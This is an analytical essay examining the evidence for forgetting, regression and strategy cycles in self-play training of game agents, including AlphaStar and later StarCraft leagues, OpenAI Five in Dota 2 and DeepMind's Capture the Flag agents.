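Vinyals and colleagues also played all the saved players against one another. They counted three players as an intransitive triple if the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each in at least 70% of games. This threshold excludes most of the cycles that arise by chance among equally strong players. The results contained around 3,000,000 such triples with at least one exploiter, and around 200 made up only of main agents.

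The two counts are hard to compare directly because the league saved far more exploiters than main agents. Among 900 players there are about 121 million possible groups of three. If about 250 of the players were main agents, only 2.6 million of those groups contained main agents alone. By that estimate, about one in 40 groups with an exploiter formed a ring, compared with one in 13,000 groups without one. The rate was therefore over 300 times as high with exploiters, while the ratio of the raw counts is 15,000 to 1.

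The league's design should produce this many rings among exploiters. Each exploiter is trained to find one weakness, often from a fresh start, rather than to play well against everyone. One might beat the current main agent with invisible units but lose to any other exploiter that builds detectors. The league is also a skewed sample of StarCraft strategies, so the count reflects how DeepMind trained the agents more than how often StarCraft strategies counter one another in general. Most of the triples consist of players from separate training runs, so they are not evidence of strategy cycles.

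The 200 triples among main agents are more informative. Three copies of the same main agent, saved in the order 1, 2, 3, can form a ring in only two ways. In one, 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, so copy 3 loses to copy 1, which copy 2 could beat. In the other, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, so copy 3 loses to copy 2, which copy 1 could beat. In both cases, the latest copy has forgotten how to beat an opponent that an earlier copy could beat. With a 70% threshold, the win rate against that opponent has fallen from at least 70% for the earlier copy to at most 30% for the latest.

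Nobody outside DeepMind can tell how many of the 200 are of this kind. A ring can also include main agents of different races, without any forgetting, for example if the Terran agent does well against Zerg, the Zerg agent against Protoss and the Protoss agent against Terran. The count therefore puts an upper limit of about 200 on severe rings within a single main agent's history, but no limit on milder forgetting, since the 46% in the ablation would have been far below the threshold.

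### Does the league cycle or regress?

Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium repeatedly during training and found that it gave old players little weight. They conclude that their learning algorithm "does not cycle or regress". The evidence better supports their more careful claim, in the caption to the same result, that the latest strategies largely dominate earlier ones "without much forgetting or cycling".

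The example in the caption shows some intransitivity. The league created player 40 on day 20. It entered the equilibrium immediately and stayed there for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it. A main agent saves a copy about every 11 hours, so if player 40's successor had beaten it and done at least as well against everyone else, player 40 would have dropped out within half a day. It stayed through about ten more saves, so for several days it did something that its successors did not do better.

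Low weight in the equilibrium is also compatible with forgetting. Suppose three recent players form a ring, each beating the next 60% of the time, so that each has a third of the weight. An old player beats one of them 60% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against each of the other two. It averages 27% against the mixture and gets no weight, even though one of the recent players cannot beat it. The equilibrium can show that the league as a whole no longer needs an old player, but not that each current agent can beat it. (The text describes an equilibrium over all players, whereas the axis of the plot numbers only main agents, up to about 80, so the weight of the exploiters is unclear.)

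A strategy cycle could also go undetected if skill improved at the same time. If a main agent switched from ground units to air units and back, controlling them better each time, the second ground player would beat the first, and the equilibrium would move to the newest player throughout. Only records of what the agents built could reveal the return to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues charted the average number of each unit that the Protoss agents built, and described the changes as "a diverse strategic progression". But they did not test whether main agents returned to an earlier combination of units because it had started winning again.

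The league's rules are another reason for caution. DeepMind reserved 15% of a main agent's games partly for opponents the agent had forgotten how to beat, so the developers evidently expected some forgetting. The rule alone doesn't prove that the agents forgot much, because those games became self-play when there was nothing to relearn. Vinyals and colleagues don't report how often the games went to self-play, which would have been direct evidence.

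The evidence against an overall regression is stronger. Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 agents outside the league, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a steadily growing share of them. The axis label and the text both support this reading of the rising curve, although the caption mistakenly describes it as the share of test agents that beat the main agents. The measure is coarse because a strategy counts as beaten if the main agents win more than 80 of 160 games, so a fall in their win rate from 95% to 55% against one strategy would leave the curve unchanged.

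AlphaStar also improved against people as training went on. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the imitation agents ranked above 84% of players. The agents from day 27 were in the top 0.5%, and the final ones averaged in the top 0.15%. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not measure how well people could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

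They also interpret the main exploiters' declining results as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. The exploiters might instead have become worse at finding weaknesses, and later leagues provide some evidence for that.

### What later StarCraft leagues found

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt at Tencent to repeat AlphaStar's method with far less computing power, training Zerg agents on one map. The researchers first copied AlphaStar's design with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, which together generated data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The main agent kept improving, but in several attempts it settled within days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. Over five days, most other Zerg units disappeared from the whole league. A 20-day run with an earlier network produced a similarly narrow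 range of units.

Many tactics fell out of use and no counter-strategy brought them back, which is almost the opposite of a strategy cycle. Han and colleagues suspect that the agents explored too little. With so little computing power, an exploiter that was repeatedly reset to the imitation network could hardly catch up with a main agent that was never reset.

The shortage of computing power may not be the whole explanation, because AlphaStar's Zerg agent also used few types of unit against other Zerg players. Han and colleagues counted the units it built in its games against people and found only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens in this match-up. They suggest that variety is hard to maintain in Zerg against Zerg, and that training all three races together made AlphaStar's league more diverse. An earlier version of their paper also suggested that the best play in this match-up may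 not need much variety.

They restored variety by changing where exploiters start. They trained six extra imitation agents, each on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers, and started some exploiters from these. Another new type of exploiter continued training from an older one that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. With the same computing power as the copied design, this league kept producing a much wider range of units. On day 33 of one run, the main agent won more than half its games against almost all of the 117 saved players. After 57 days of training, which also used hand-written rules to guide the main agent, the final agents won all 24 games against two players ranked Master and 11 of 12 against two ranked Grandmaster, the highest rank.

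Han and colleagues observed something closer to the first half of a strategy cycle. For a time, the main agent built Spore Crawlers, which shoot at flying units, whenever an opponent walled off its base, even though the agent had seen no flying units. A strong exploiter in the league was walling itself in at the time and quickly producing Mutalisks, which fly. Han and colleagues call this overfitting to a strong exploiter. The habit faded, but they do not report that it later came back, which a full cycle would require.

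*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, published in 2023 by another Tencent team, Huang, Wu and colleagues, re-examined how robust AlphaStar's main agents were. It reports that in the published games, some Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. The agents of January 2019 had favoured this kind of attack early in training and later discarded it. One of DeepMind's own test agents was built around a cannon rush, so steady improvement on that test did not guarantee a defence against people who used the strategy.

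It is unclear whether this is forgetting, because the January agents came from a different training run and nobody has reported playing earlier checkpoints of the October agents against these rushes. The main agents may never have learned to stop a cannon rush as people play it. Huang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout and so lacked information about its opponent's plans.

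Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent and the rest of the league. They suggest that as the main agent gets stronger, an exploiter has more difficulty finding a weakness by searching freely from the imitation network. This weakens DeepMind's interpretation of the decline in its own main exploiters, since an exploiter can fail against a main agent that still has serious weaknesses. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to the original league. Huang and colleagues trained each agent on 11,000 steps a second, compared with AlphaStar's 50,000, so their exploiters may have declined because they had less training. Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger throughout training, even though they restarted about every two days on average.

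Huang and colleagues gave their exploiters more direction. Some start from the latest main agent and practise one opening plan that already works well for that agent, looking for flaws in how it handles units. Others start from the imitation network and follow plans that the main agent has hardly explored. The team also trained all agents to predict the opponent's strategy and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction. Their agent won 35 games and lost 30 against four professional Protoss players in repeated matches, which DeepMind's evaluation had left out. Two of the series were 20 games long and ended in a tie.

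## Forgetting and lost skill in OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 team while DeepMind was training AlphaStar, and it also made its agents play past versions of themselves to prevent forgetting. Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI published no measurement of how much its agents forgot. It did describe several occasions when they lost skill or picked up a bad habit, and it traced most of these to changes in the game or the network.

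Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, who each control one character, called a hero. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of the map, connected by three paths called lanes. Heroes collect gold and experience and buy items. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base.

### The 80/20 rule

When OpenAI (2018) announced the system in June, it said that the agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones to avoid "strategy collapse". Berner and colleagues later explained that strategy collapse can occur because an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat the version just before it, so it may forget how to play against a wide variety of other opponents.

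For the 20% of games against past versions, the system keeps a score $q_i$ for each past version *i* and picks that version with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

If the past version wins, its score stays the same. If the current agent wins, the past version's score falls:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where *N* is the number of past versions. Every ten iterations, the system adds the current agent to the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. The training run had passed iteration 220,000 by April 2019, so the pool could have grown to about 22,000 versions.

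Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each version plays. If three past versions have equal scores, each has a probability of 1/3, so $Np_i$ is 1 and a defeat lowers a version's score by 0.01. If one of the three instead had a probability of 0.1, each defeat would lower its score by about 0.033, which makes up for its playing less often. On average, a version's score falls by $0.01\,x_i/N$ per game against the pool, where $x_i$ is the current agent's win rate against that version.

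The table shows three versions that start with equal scores, assuming their win rates stay constant at the values from the AlphaStar example.

| Agent's win rate | Share at the start | After 300 games | After 3,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33.3% | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 45.6% | 98.1% |

Like AlphaStar's prioritised self-play, this method concentrates on opponents that the agent cannot yet beat, but it reacts more slowly to forgetting because scores can only fall. After 3,000 games, the easiest version's score is 6.5 below the hardest one's. If the agent then completely forgets how to beat the easiest version and learns to beat the other two 95% of the time, the easiest version's score stays the same while the others fall. The agent needs about 2,050 more games before it is as likely to play the easiest version as the one that used to be hardest.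 That delay grows in proportion to the number of past versions. AlphaStar's league avoided it by running separate evaluation matches.

### Did OpenAI observe a collapse?

Berner and colleagues report no run without past opponents. Past opponents made up 20% of games in OpenAI Five's training, in a second full run called Rerun, and in the small runs that varied one setting at a time. Those small runs tested batch size, old data, exploration settings and the number of heroes, but not the choice of opponents. The researchers say they settled many details, even some large ones, through preliminary work without full ablations. The published evidence therefore shows only that OpenAI tried to prevent strategy collapse in Dota 2. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, states as fact that the 80/20 split avoids it.

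OpenAI had some reason to expect problems from training an agent only against its latest opponent. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies to wrestle in a sumo ring. Three of the five researchers later worked on OpenAI Five. They trained four agents that differed only in how far back in training their opponents came from, then played them against one another. Among humanoid bodies, the agent that had faced only the latest opponent won 25% of its games, compared with 63% for the agent whose opponents came from the most recent half of training and 35% for the one whose opponents came from the whole of training. Among four-legged bodies, drawing opponents from the whole of training worked best, with a 50% win rate compared with 34% for the latest opponent alone.

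These results show that the choice of opponents affects strength, but they don't measure forgetting, because no agent played its own earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues came closer to observing strategy collapse when they trained agents for a very long time. Each agent became good against its own opponent but worse against others, and win rates oscillated as the two adapted to each other. Playing against past versions had not fully prevented this, so they trained several agents together.

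Later evidence on training against past opponents is mixed. In AlphaStar's ablation, playing them half the time greatly reduced forgetting without making the agent weaker. By contrast, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that agents for the card game Big 2 did better when they always played their current selves. With PPO, the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used, these agents had win rates one to three percentage points higher than agents that played saved versions. The paper attributes this to old versions offering more variety but a weaker learning signal. However, it compared strength rather than forgetting and did not test a mixture like OpenAI's.

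*Syllabus* (2024) found no difference between the methods in a simple laser-tag game, but its test opponent moved at random, so a narrow agent could have done as well as a versatile one. *TiZero* (2023), a football program, used the 80/20 split only for the first stage of each training cycle. Once the agent won 80% of its games, it trained against the whole pool, playing more games against the opponents it was less likely to beat.

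Berner and colleagues plotted how often each past version of OpenAI Five was sampled as an opponent at several points in early training. The sampled opponents were mostly recent versions at first and later included many more old ones, which they attribute to slower progress. Forgetting could produce the same spread, because an old version's sampling score stops falling when the agent can no longer beat it. Win rates against each past version would probably distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI did not publish them.

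The ratings cannot replace those win rates. To rate a new version, OpenAI ran 750 games between it and reference agents of known strength, mostly saved versions of OpenAI Five. OpenAI tried to use only reference agents within 10 TrueSkill points of the new version, against which it should win between 15% and 85% of games. This avoided games that would reveal little about overall strength. But if an agent began losing to a version rated 40 points below it, the ratings would probably miss this, because the rating games would be unlikely to include that version.

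### Surgery on a running system

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, the publisher of Dota 2 changed the game, and OpenAI gave the agents new information, new actions and a larger network. Training from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the developers transferred the trained parameters to the changed network, a procedure they called surgery. They did this more than twenty times, not counting many failed attempts.

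The aim was for the agent to play exactly as well after the operation as before. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its inputs *x* by a table of parameters *W*, and the developers add some inputs. If the parameters for the new inputs start at zero, the output doesn't change:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x\\ x_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix} = Wx.$$

Training can then change the zeros to useful values. OpenAI could not use zeros when it doubled the network's memory layer in August 2018, because the new units would all have received identical updates and stayed identical. It gave them small random values instead, choosing the largest size that did not noticeably lower the rating. After each surgery, it also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero for several hours so that the rest of the system could settle.

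Surgery could also weaken the protection against forgetting, because past versions needed the same operation to run on the new code. If it damaged them, they would play worse and become less useful as opponents. Even a successful operation preserves skill only until training resumes. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, describe a tool that automatically works out which parameters to keep, but leave open how to continue training afterwards without scrambling the transferred parameters.

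Regressions are harder to identify when the game itself changes. Until August 2018, each hero in OpenAI Five's games had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. In *The International 2018* (2018), a post about two losses to top players at that year's world championship, OpenAI says it had switched to the normal single courier only six days earlier. It had expected the change to lower performance temporarily. Such a drop would not show that the agent had forgotten anything, because the results before and after the change come from slightly different games. OpenAI did not blame the losses on the courier change, and it published no ratings from before and after the switch. Its staff had also changed the learning rate repeatedly in the last days before the matches, which they later described as a mistake.

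Changes to the game bias OpenAI's long-term comparisons too. OpenAI (2019) reported that the April 2019 agent won 99.9% of games against the version from the 2018 championship, but noted in a footnote that the two played on the current version of Dota 2, which gave the newer agent an advantage. The main published rating curve has the same bias because OpenAI also rated old agents in the final version of the game. This evidence that early agents were weaker is therefore less reliable than a fall in rating within one version of the game would be.

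### Handing over Buyback

When a hero dies in Dota 2, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back immediately, which is called Buyback. At first, a hand-written script made this decision for OpenAI Five. When the developers gave the network control of Buyback in all games at once, the network made worse decisions than the script had.

Berner and colleagues say that every hero on both sides now often misused Buyback, so the agent adapted its whole strategy to such games and its overall skill dropped significantly. They thought the agent would probably have recovered, but perhaps only after repeating a large part of its training.

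As a remedy, the OpenAI Five developers introduced new features gradually, which they called annealing. The share of training games that used a new feature started at 0% and rose slowly to 100%. If the agent's rating fell during this process, the developers went back to an earlier version and raised the share more slowly. Buyback appears in the list of successful changes under 14 December 2018.

The developers describe this as a regression, but they don't report its size or give a rating curve for the failed attempt. It may have involved two separate losses. The agent became weaker as soon as the network replaced a better script, before any learning. Training then changed the rest of its strategy, and the agent may have forgotten how to play well when heroes use Buyback sensibly. The developers don't report a test that separates the two losses. They could have returned control of Buyback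 to the script after the strategy had changed. If the rating had stayed low, the agent would have lost skill in other parts of the game.

The explanation is plausible because self-play provides no outside example of good play. All ten heroes in OpenAI Five's games ran on the same unskilled network, so none of them could demonstrate the right use of Buyback. Gradual introduction (annealing) kept most games normal while the network learned. However, Berner and colleagues report no matched pair of runs with and without annealing, so the evidence for the remedy is their experience of using it.

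They also mention a different problem with new actions. An agent that uses a new action badly at first might quickly learn never to use it. It would then miss the few situations where the action helps, and might also unlearn parts of the game that depend on it. Such unlearning would be forgetting, but they name no action or opponent, so nobody else can check it. The agent did eventually learn to use Buyback. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. Player.One reported that OpenAI Five's unusually early buybacks in the match helped it by keeping up the pressure on OG.

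### Rerun and the Divine Rapier

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch using the final network architecture and the final version of the game. Training took two months and used about a fifth of the original run's computing power. Rerun won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, and its rating was still rising when the developers stopped training.

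The original OpenAI Five agent levelled off at a lower strength than Rerun, but this was not a regression, since it had not been stronger before. Part of the gap could be there because Rerun had a simpler training schedule or because it played the final version of the game from the start, rather than because surgery had done accumulated damage to the original agent. The original agent had switched to that version only eight days before facing OG.

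Rerun had a problem with the Divine Rapier that OpenAI had not seen in the original run. This valuable weapon drops when its owner dies, and teammates or enemies can pick it up. As the agents began using it, their average reward and their rating against the reference agents both fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, and the rating kept improving.

This is the clearest regression in OpenAI's account, because the developers measured it against fixed opponents and then removed the suspected cause. It probably also involved forgetting. The 83 reference agents had ratings from 0 to 254, about three points apart on average, so an agent whose rating falls by several points will usually drop below at least one that it used to beat. Berner and colleagues do not give the size of the fall or describe any strategy that came back, so there is no sign of a cycle.

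Their explanation for the difference between the two runs involves a setting called team spirit, which controls how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, training gives that hero the reward

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho,$$

where *τ* is team spirit. In the original run, the developers had already raised *τ* to 1 when they added the Rapier in November 2018. Rerun included the item from the beginning, with *τ* at 0.3 and later 0.8.

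Suppose the hero with the Rapier earns 10 and the four teammates earn nothing, so the team's average is 2. The table gives each hero's reward under this formula.

| Team spirit | Hero with the Rapier | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the hero dies and a teammate picks up the Rapier, the first hero's reward drops from 7.6 to 0.6 when team spirit is 0.3, but does not change when team spirit is 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that large swings in reward prevented the network from learning a reliable value estimate, which training uses to judge each action.

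The ban is good evidence that the Rapier caused the fall, but it doesn't test this explanation. To test it, OpenAI would have needed a run with the Rapier allowed and team spirit set to 1 from the start. Sharing rewards within the team also doesn't protect it when an enemy picks up the weapon. The original agent had trained for five months before it encountered the Rapier, so it may simply have been skilled enough to cope. It is also unclear how the "negative feedback loop" that Berner and colleagues describe would work, because scripts decided which items to buy.

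### Habits that looked like lost skill

At one stage, all five heroes tended to crowd into a single lane and fight anyone who approached. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. In response, OpenAI randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes in training games and, until a randomly chosen point in each game, penalised it for every second it spent elsewhere.

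The developers describe the crowding as a local minimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. If one hero moved to another lane, the other four would have to fight five opponents. The developers do not report that earlier agents had used the lanes better, so the crowding was neither forgetting nor a regression.

Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, found little difference, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The original problem may still have been real, because much else had changed by then. Earlier agents may have needed the assignments because they gave less weight to distant rewards. According to OpenAI's 2018 post, rewards lost half their value every 46 seconds at the start of training, a planning horizon of about a minute. The standard horizon in the later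 small experiments was three minutes, which would make resources in the other lanes count for more.

Group fighting persisted. The 2018 post lists an attack by all five heroes among the advanced strategies that the agents learned with further training. Later versions still relied on large fights but learned to avoid them and collect resources when they were behind. Lane crowding might be a tactic that faded, but OpenAI did not publish how often it happened. The penalty for leaving a lane would also have reduced it directly, whether or not the agents had found a better tactic.

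An earlier OpenAI program for one-against-one Dota matches shows that developers can mistake a new tactic for lost skill. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a test of a new version shortly before a match against a leading professional. The bot lost a lot of health in the first wave of fighting, and the team considered going back to an older version. They then noticed that it played extremely well afterwards, and that losing health early lured other bots into attacking too aggressively. The team used an older bot for the first wave only, until more self-play fixed the problem by teaching the new bot to counter the lure.

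A new tactic, such as the lure, and its counter make up the first half of a strategy cycle, but OpenAI did not report that the lure returned. The team would have discarded a strong version of the bot if they had judged it only by its in-game health.

### The 128 parameters

In a brief experiment, OpenAI chose one of four team-spirit values at random for each game and gave the network a set of 128 learned parameters corresponding to that value. The developers abandoned the idea, but their surgery tools could not easily remove parts of a network, so they left the set for one value permanently in place.

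Much later, a team member investigating a failed surgery set all 128 numbers to zero. The changed agent won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one, a gain of roughly 35 Elo points. Changing the numbers in random directions always made the agent worse.

This gain came from editing the network by hand, so it is not evidence of a regression. There would be a regression if an earlier version without these parameters had been stronger, but OpenAI does not report such a comparison. The developers also did not know why zero was special. Because the 128 numbers never changed during a game, training could have produced the same effect by adjusting other parameters.

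They could better explain why training had not found the improvement. Victory was only one part of the reward, and the edited agent won more games but earned about the same reward, so training did little to favor the change. An agent's reward can therefore stay level while its strength changes. OpenAI's 2018 comparison of training with and without known bugs also shows that a strong agent can have hidden faults.

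### Opening the agent to the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online, in an event called Arena, to find out whether people could exploit the agent. Players at a live event had already found three reliable ways to beat OpenAI's 2017 one-against-one bot, one of which was to lead a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell.

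OpenAI Five won 7,215 of its 7,257 games in Arena, or 99.4%. The 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams. OpenAI counted a game as a win if the human team left early, which happened 3,140 times. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first loss came after 459 games, about six hours into the event.

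An agent with a severe strategy collapse, able to beat only its recent selves, would probably have lost much more often in Arena, where it faced thousands of unfamiliar teams, many of which were trying to find its weaknesses. Arena is therefore good evidence that the final agent was versatile, within a game limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It doesn't show that this versatility came from playing 20% of training games against past versions. OpenAI also randomised the heroes, their items and their starting strength during training, partly to prepare the agent for different human strategies.

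The losses were also spread unevenly, which the average does not show. Teams played little more than two games each on average, so most had no time to learn from their mistakes. One team won ten games, accounting for nearly a quarter of OpenAI Five's losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that only three other teams won three in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins consistently used split-pushing, in which players attack in different lanes instead of gathering for one large fight.

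Split-pushing would work well against a team that relies on group fights. Berner and colleagues note that early versions of OpenAI Five fell far behind when the other team avoided fighting at the start. The agent may have kept this weakness from those versions, or it may have learned a defence and later lost it because its opponents in self-play rarely split up. OpenAI has not reported how any earlier version performed against split-pushing.

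## Tactics that appeared and faded in Capture the Flag and other games

DeepMind measured how its Capture the Flag agents' tactics changed during training by counting how often they defended their own base, followed a teammate or waited in the opponents' base. These tactics came and went while the agents kept getting stronger. OpenAI published few such measurements for its Dota 2 agents.

In Capture the Flag, two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag, carrying it home and touching their own flag, which must be at their base. Players can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. DeepMind's training games had two players on each side and lasted five minutes. The software generated a new maze for every indoor game and picked outdoor maps from about 1,000 made in advance, so agents could not rely on memorising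 one layout.

### A population with evolving rewards

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents in parallel, each for about 450,000 games. To set up a game, their system picked one agent at random and drew its teammate and both opponents from the other 29, favouring agents of similar strength. If *x* is the first agent's estimated chance of beating a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw was proportional to

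$$e^{-18\,(x-0.5)^2}.$$

A candidate as strong as the first agent has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.49 if the first agent beats the candidate 70% of the time, and to 0.06 if it beats the candidate 90% of the time.

All four players in a Capture the Flag training match came from the current population, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also trained against frozen past versions. Once the whole Capture the Flag population had dropped a tactic, nothing in training preserved a defence against it.

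An agent that received a reward only for winning learned nothing, so DeepMind gave each agent internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or conceding a capture. The weights of these rewards started at random values between 0.1 and 10 and changed as the population evolved.

The system regularly compared pairs of agents. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger agent's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change its weights this way again. In this way, reward weights that led to more wins could spread. (Jaderberg and colleagues give the condition for copying as an estimated win probability below 70%. Read literally, this would include evenly matched pairs, so they probably meant that the stronger agent needed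 at least a 70% chance of winning.)

### Sorting two-second clips

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for recurring behaviours without defining them in advance. They recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed, with two copies of the agent playing against two copies of Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium skill. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 actions each. For each action, they recorded 56 yes-or-no facts, including which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag.

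A clip therefore consists of 1,680 yes-or-no values. One neural network learned to compress each clip into 128 numbers, and another learned to reconstruct the clip from them, which gives clips with similar play similar numbers. A statistical model then sorted 400,000 compressed clips into 32 clusters, and the researchers could recognise and name the behaviours in many of them. They chose the number of clusters, and a different number might have merged following a teammate with another behaviour or split it in two.

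A five-minute game yields 150 clips for each player. Counting how many fall into each cluster gives a profile of how an agent plays. Repeating the count for copies of the agent saved at different times shows how the profile changed.

The published chart shows three of the 32 clusters. Early in training, agents began camping in the opponents' base, waiting for the flag to reappear there. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Home defence became more common again towards the end.

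The agents' complete profile also changed. It resembled human players' most closely after 200,000 games, shortly after the agents' Elo rating passed that of strong human players at around 180,000 games. The agents then grew stronger and played less like people.

### Why following declined

In the DeepMind blog post *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) say that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This makes sense, since a player who runs behind the flag carrier could instead defend the base or wait for the next flag. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) describe a similar progression in simulated soccer, where a population of agents moved from random play to chasing the ball, and then showed signs of cooperation.

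There is good evidence that the final Capture the Flag agents cooperated well. In a test without opponents, two copies of the final agent captured an average of 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the scripted bots. But DeepMind did not publish this score for earlier stages of training, so readers cannot check whether teamwork improved as following teammates became less common.

Camping also complicates the explanation because it appeared before following became common. Max Jaderberg, quoted by Futurism from *The New York Times*, said an agent can camp only because it relies on its teammates. If so, the agents were already using a complementary form of teamwork when they camped. But they may have camped at first without coordinating, because a player who stands where a flag will reappear can pick it up.

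Changes in the training opponents may also have caused the decline in following. The agents faced Bot 3 in every recorded test game, so the decline was not a direct reaction to different opponents in those games. In training, however, the opponents improved along with the agents. Following might have worked against mid-training opponents but failed against later ones, and an agent that had stopped following for that reason would also follow less against Bot 3. DeepMind could have tested this by continuing to train a mid-training agent against opponents that no longer changed. If following had still declined, changes in the opponents could not have been necessary for the decline.

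The teammate in the recordings changed over training because it was always a copy of the agent itself. This can change how often following appears in the clips, even if the agent responds to each situation as before. Suppose an agent follows its teammate half the time when the teammate has the flag. If the teammate has the flag in 20% of clips, following appears in 10% of them. If later teammates carry the flag home faster and have it in only 4% of clips, following drops to 2%. DeepMind could have checked for this by measuring how often agents followed when their teammate had the flag, or by pairing a late agent with a mid-training teammate.

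The agents' internal rewards also changed. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the return of home defence is consistent with the higher penalty. The reward for picking up flags could similarly explain why camping came early, since it encourages an agent to wait where the next flag will appear.

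The case is weaker for teammate following. None of the three rewards on the chart is obviously connected to it, and DeepMind did not publish curves for the other ten, which included rewards for a teammate picking up or capturing a flag.

Even for home defence, the timing does not show whether a higher penalty led agents to defend more. Agents that already defended well might instead have won more and spread their reward weights along with their networks. A weight can also double by chance. An agent could copy others and change its weights at most about 450 times during training, which would give each weight about 22 random changes. If these changes had no effect on winning, about one weight in seven would still at least double. One or two of the 13 weights could therefore have doubled by chance alone, although agents that copied less often would have had fewer changes.

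DeepMind trained some agents with fixed rewards, using the standard Quake III Arena points, which include no penalty for conceding a capture. A chart of these agents' behaviour throughout training could have shown whether they also returned to home defence. If they did, the penalty could not have been essential to that return. But DeepMind published a behaviour profile for only one type of fixed-reward agent and did not show how it changed over time. That agent also trained only against itself and had a simpler network, so a difference in its profile could have several causes.

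Finally, agents may have stopped following because they replaced their networks with copies of stronger ones. If one agent aimed especially well but happened not to follow its teammate, following would become rare as weaker agents copied its network, even if it was never a disadvantage. Individual agents would then change suddenly, whereas ordinary learning would change them more gradually. DeepMind published a family tree of the copying events, but no behaviour curves for individual agents to compare with it. Jaderberg and colleagues list among the method's limitations that it is difficult to keep a population diverse, so a few successful ancestors could have had a large influence on all 30 agents.

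The published data rule out different test opponents as the cause and make it plausible that changing rewards brought back home defence. They cannot show whether following declined because of better teamwork, changing training opponents or copying.

### The return of home defence

In Capture the Flag, following a teammate was common at one stage of training and rare afterwards, like the early rushes that AlphaStar's agents discarded. The fully trained Capture the Flag agent could still follow a teammate, and Jaderberg and colleagues show an example game in which it did so, along with camping and home defence.

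Home defence is a better candidate for a strategy cycle because it declined and came back. But DeepMind published no match results showing that home defence lost to a newer tactic and later began winning again. Its researchers played saved copies from different stages of training in evaluation games, but published only ratings, not the results for each pair. The higher penalty for conceding captures could explain its return even if opponents developed no new tactic.

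The agents' Elo rating rose steadily to nearly 1,600, on a scale where the scripted Bot 4 has 1,000. This is good evidence against an overall regression, because Bot 4 does not change. However, improving skills such as aiming could have masked a cycle of tactics, as in AlphaStar's league.

A high rating can also hide a specific weakness, such as a lost defence against one early tactic. After six hours of practice against a pair of trained agents on a single map, two professional game testers could win consistently by avoiding the routes the agents usually took. On new maps, the testers won only 25% of games. The record shows one tactic fading and another returning, but it does not establish a strategy cycle.

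### Opening moves in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind recorded similar changes in Go. Players use standard corner sequences called joseki. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports when AlphaGo Zero first played five joseki used by human professionals, and how often each occurred during the three days of training.

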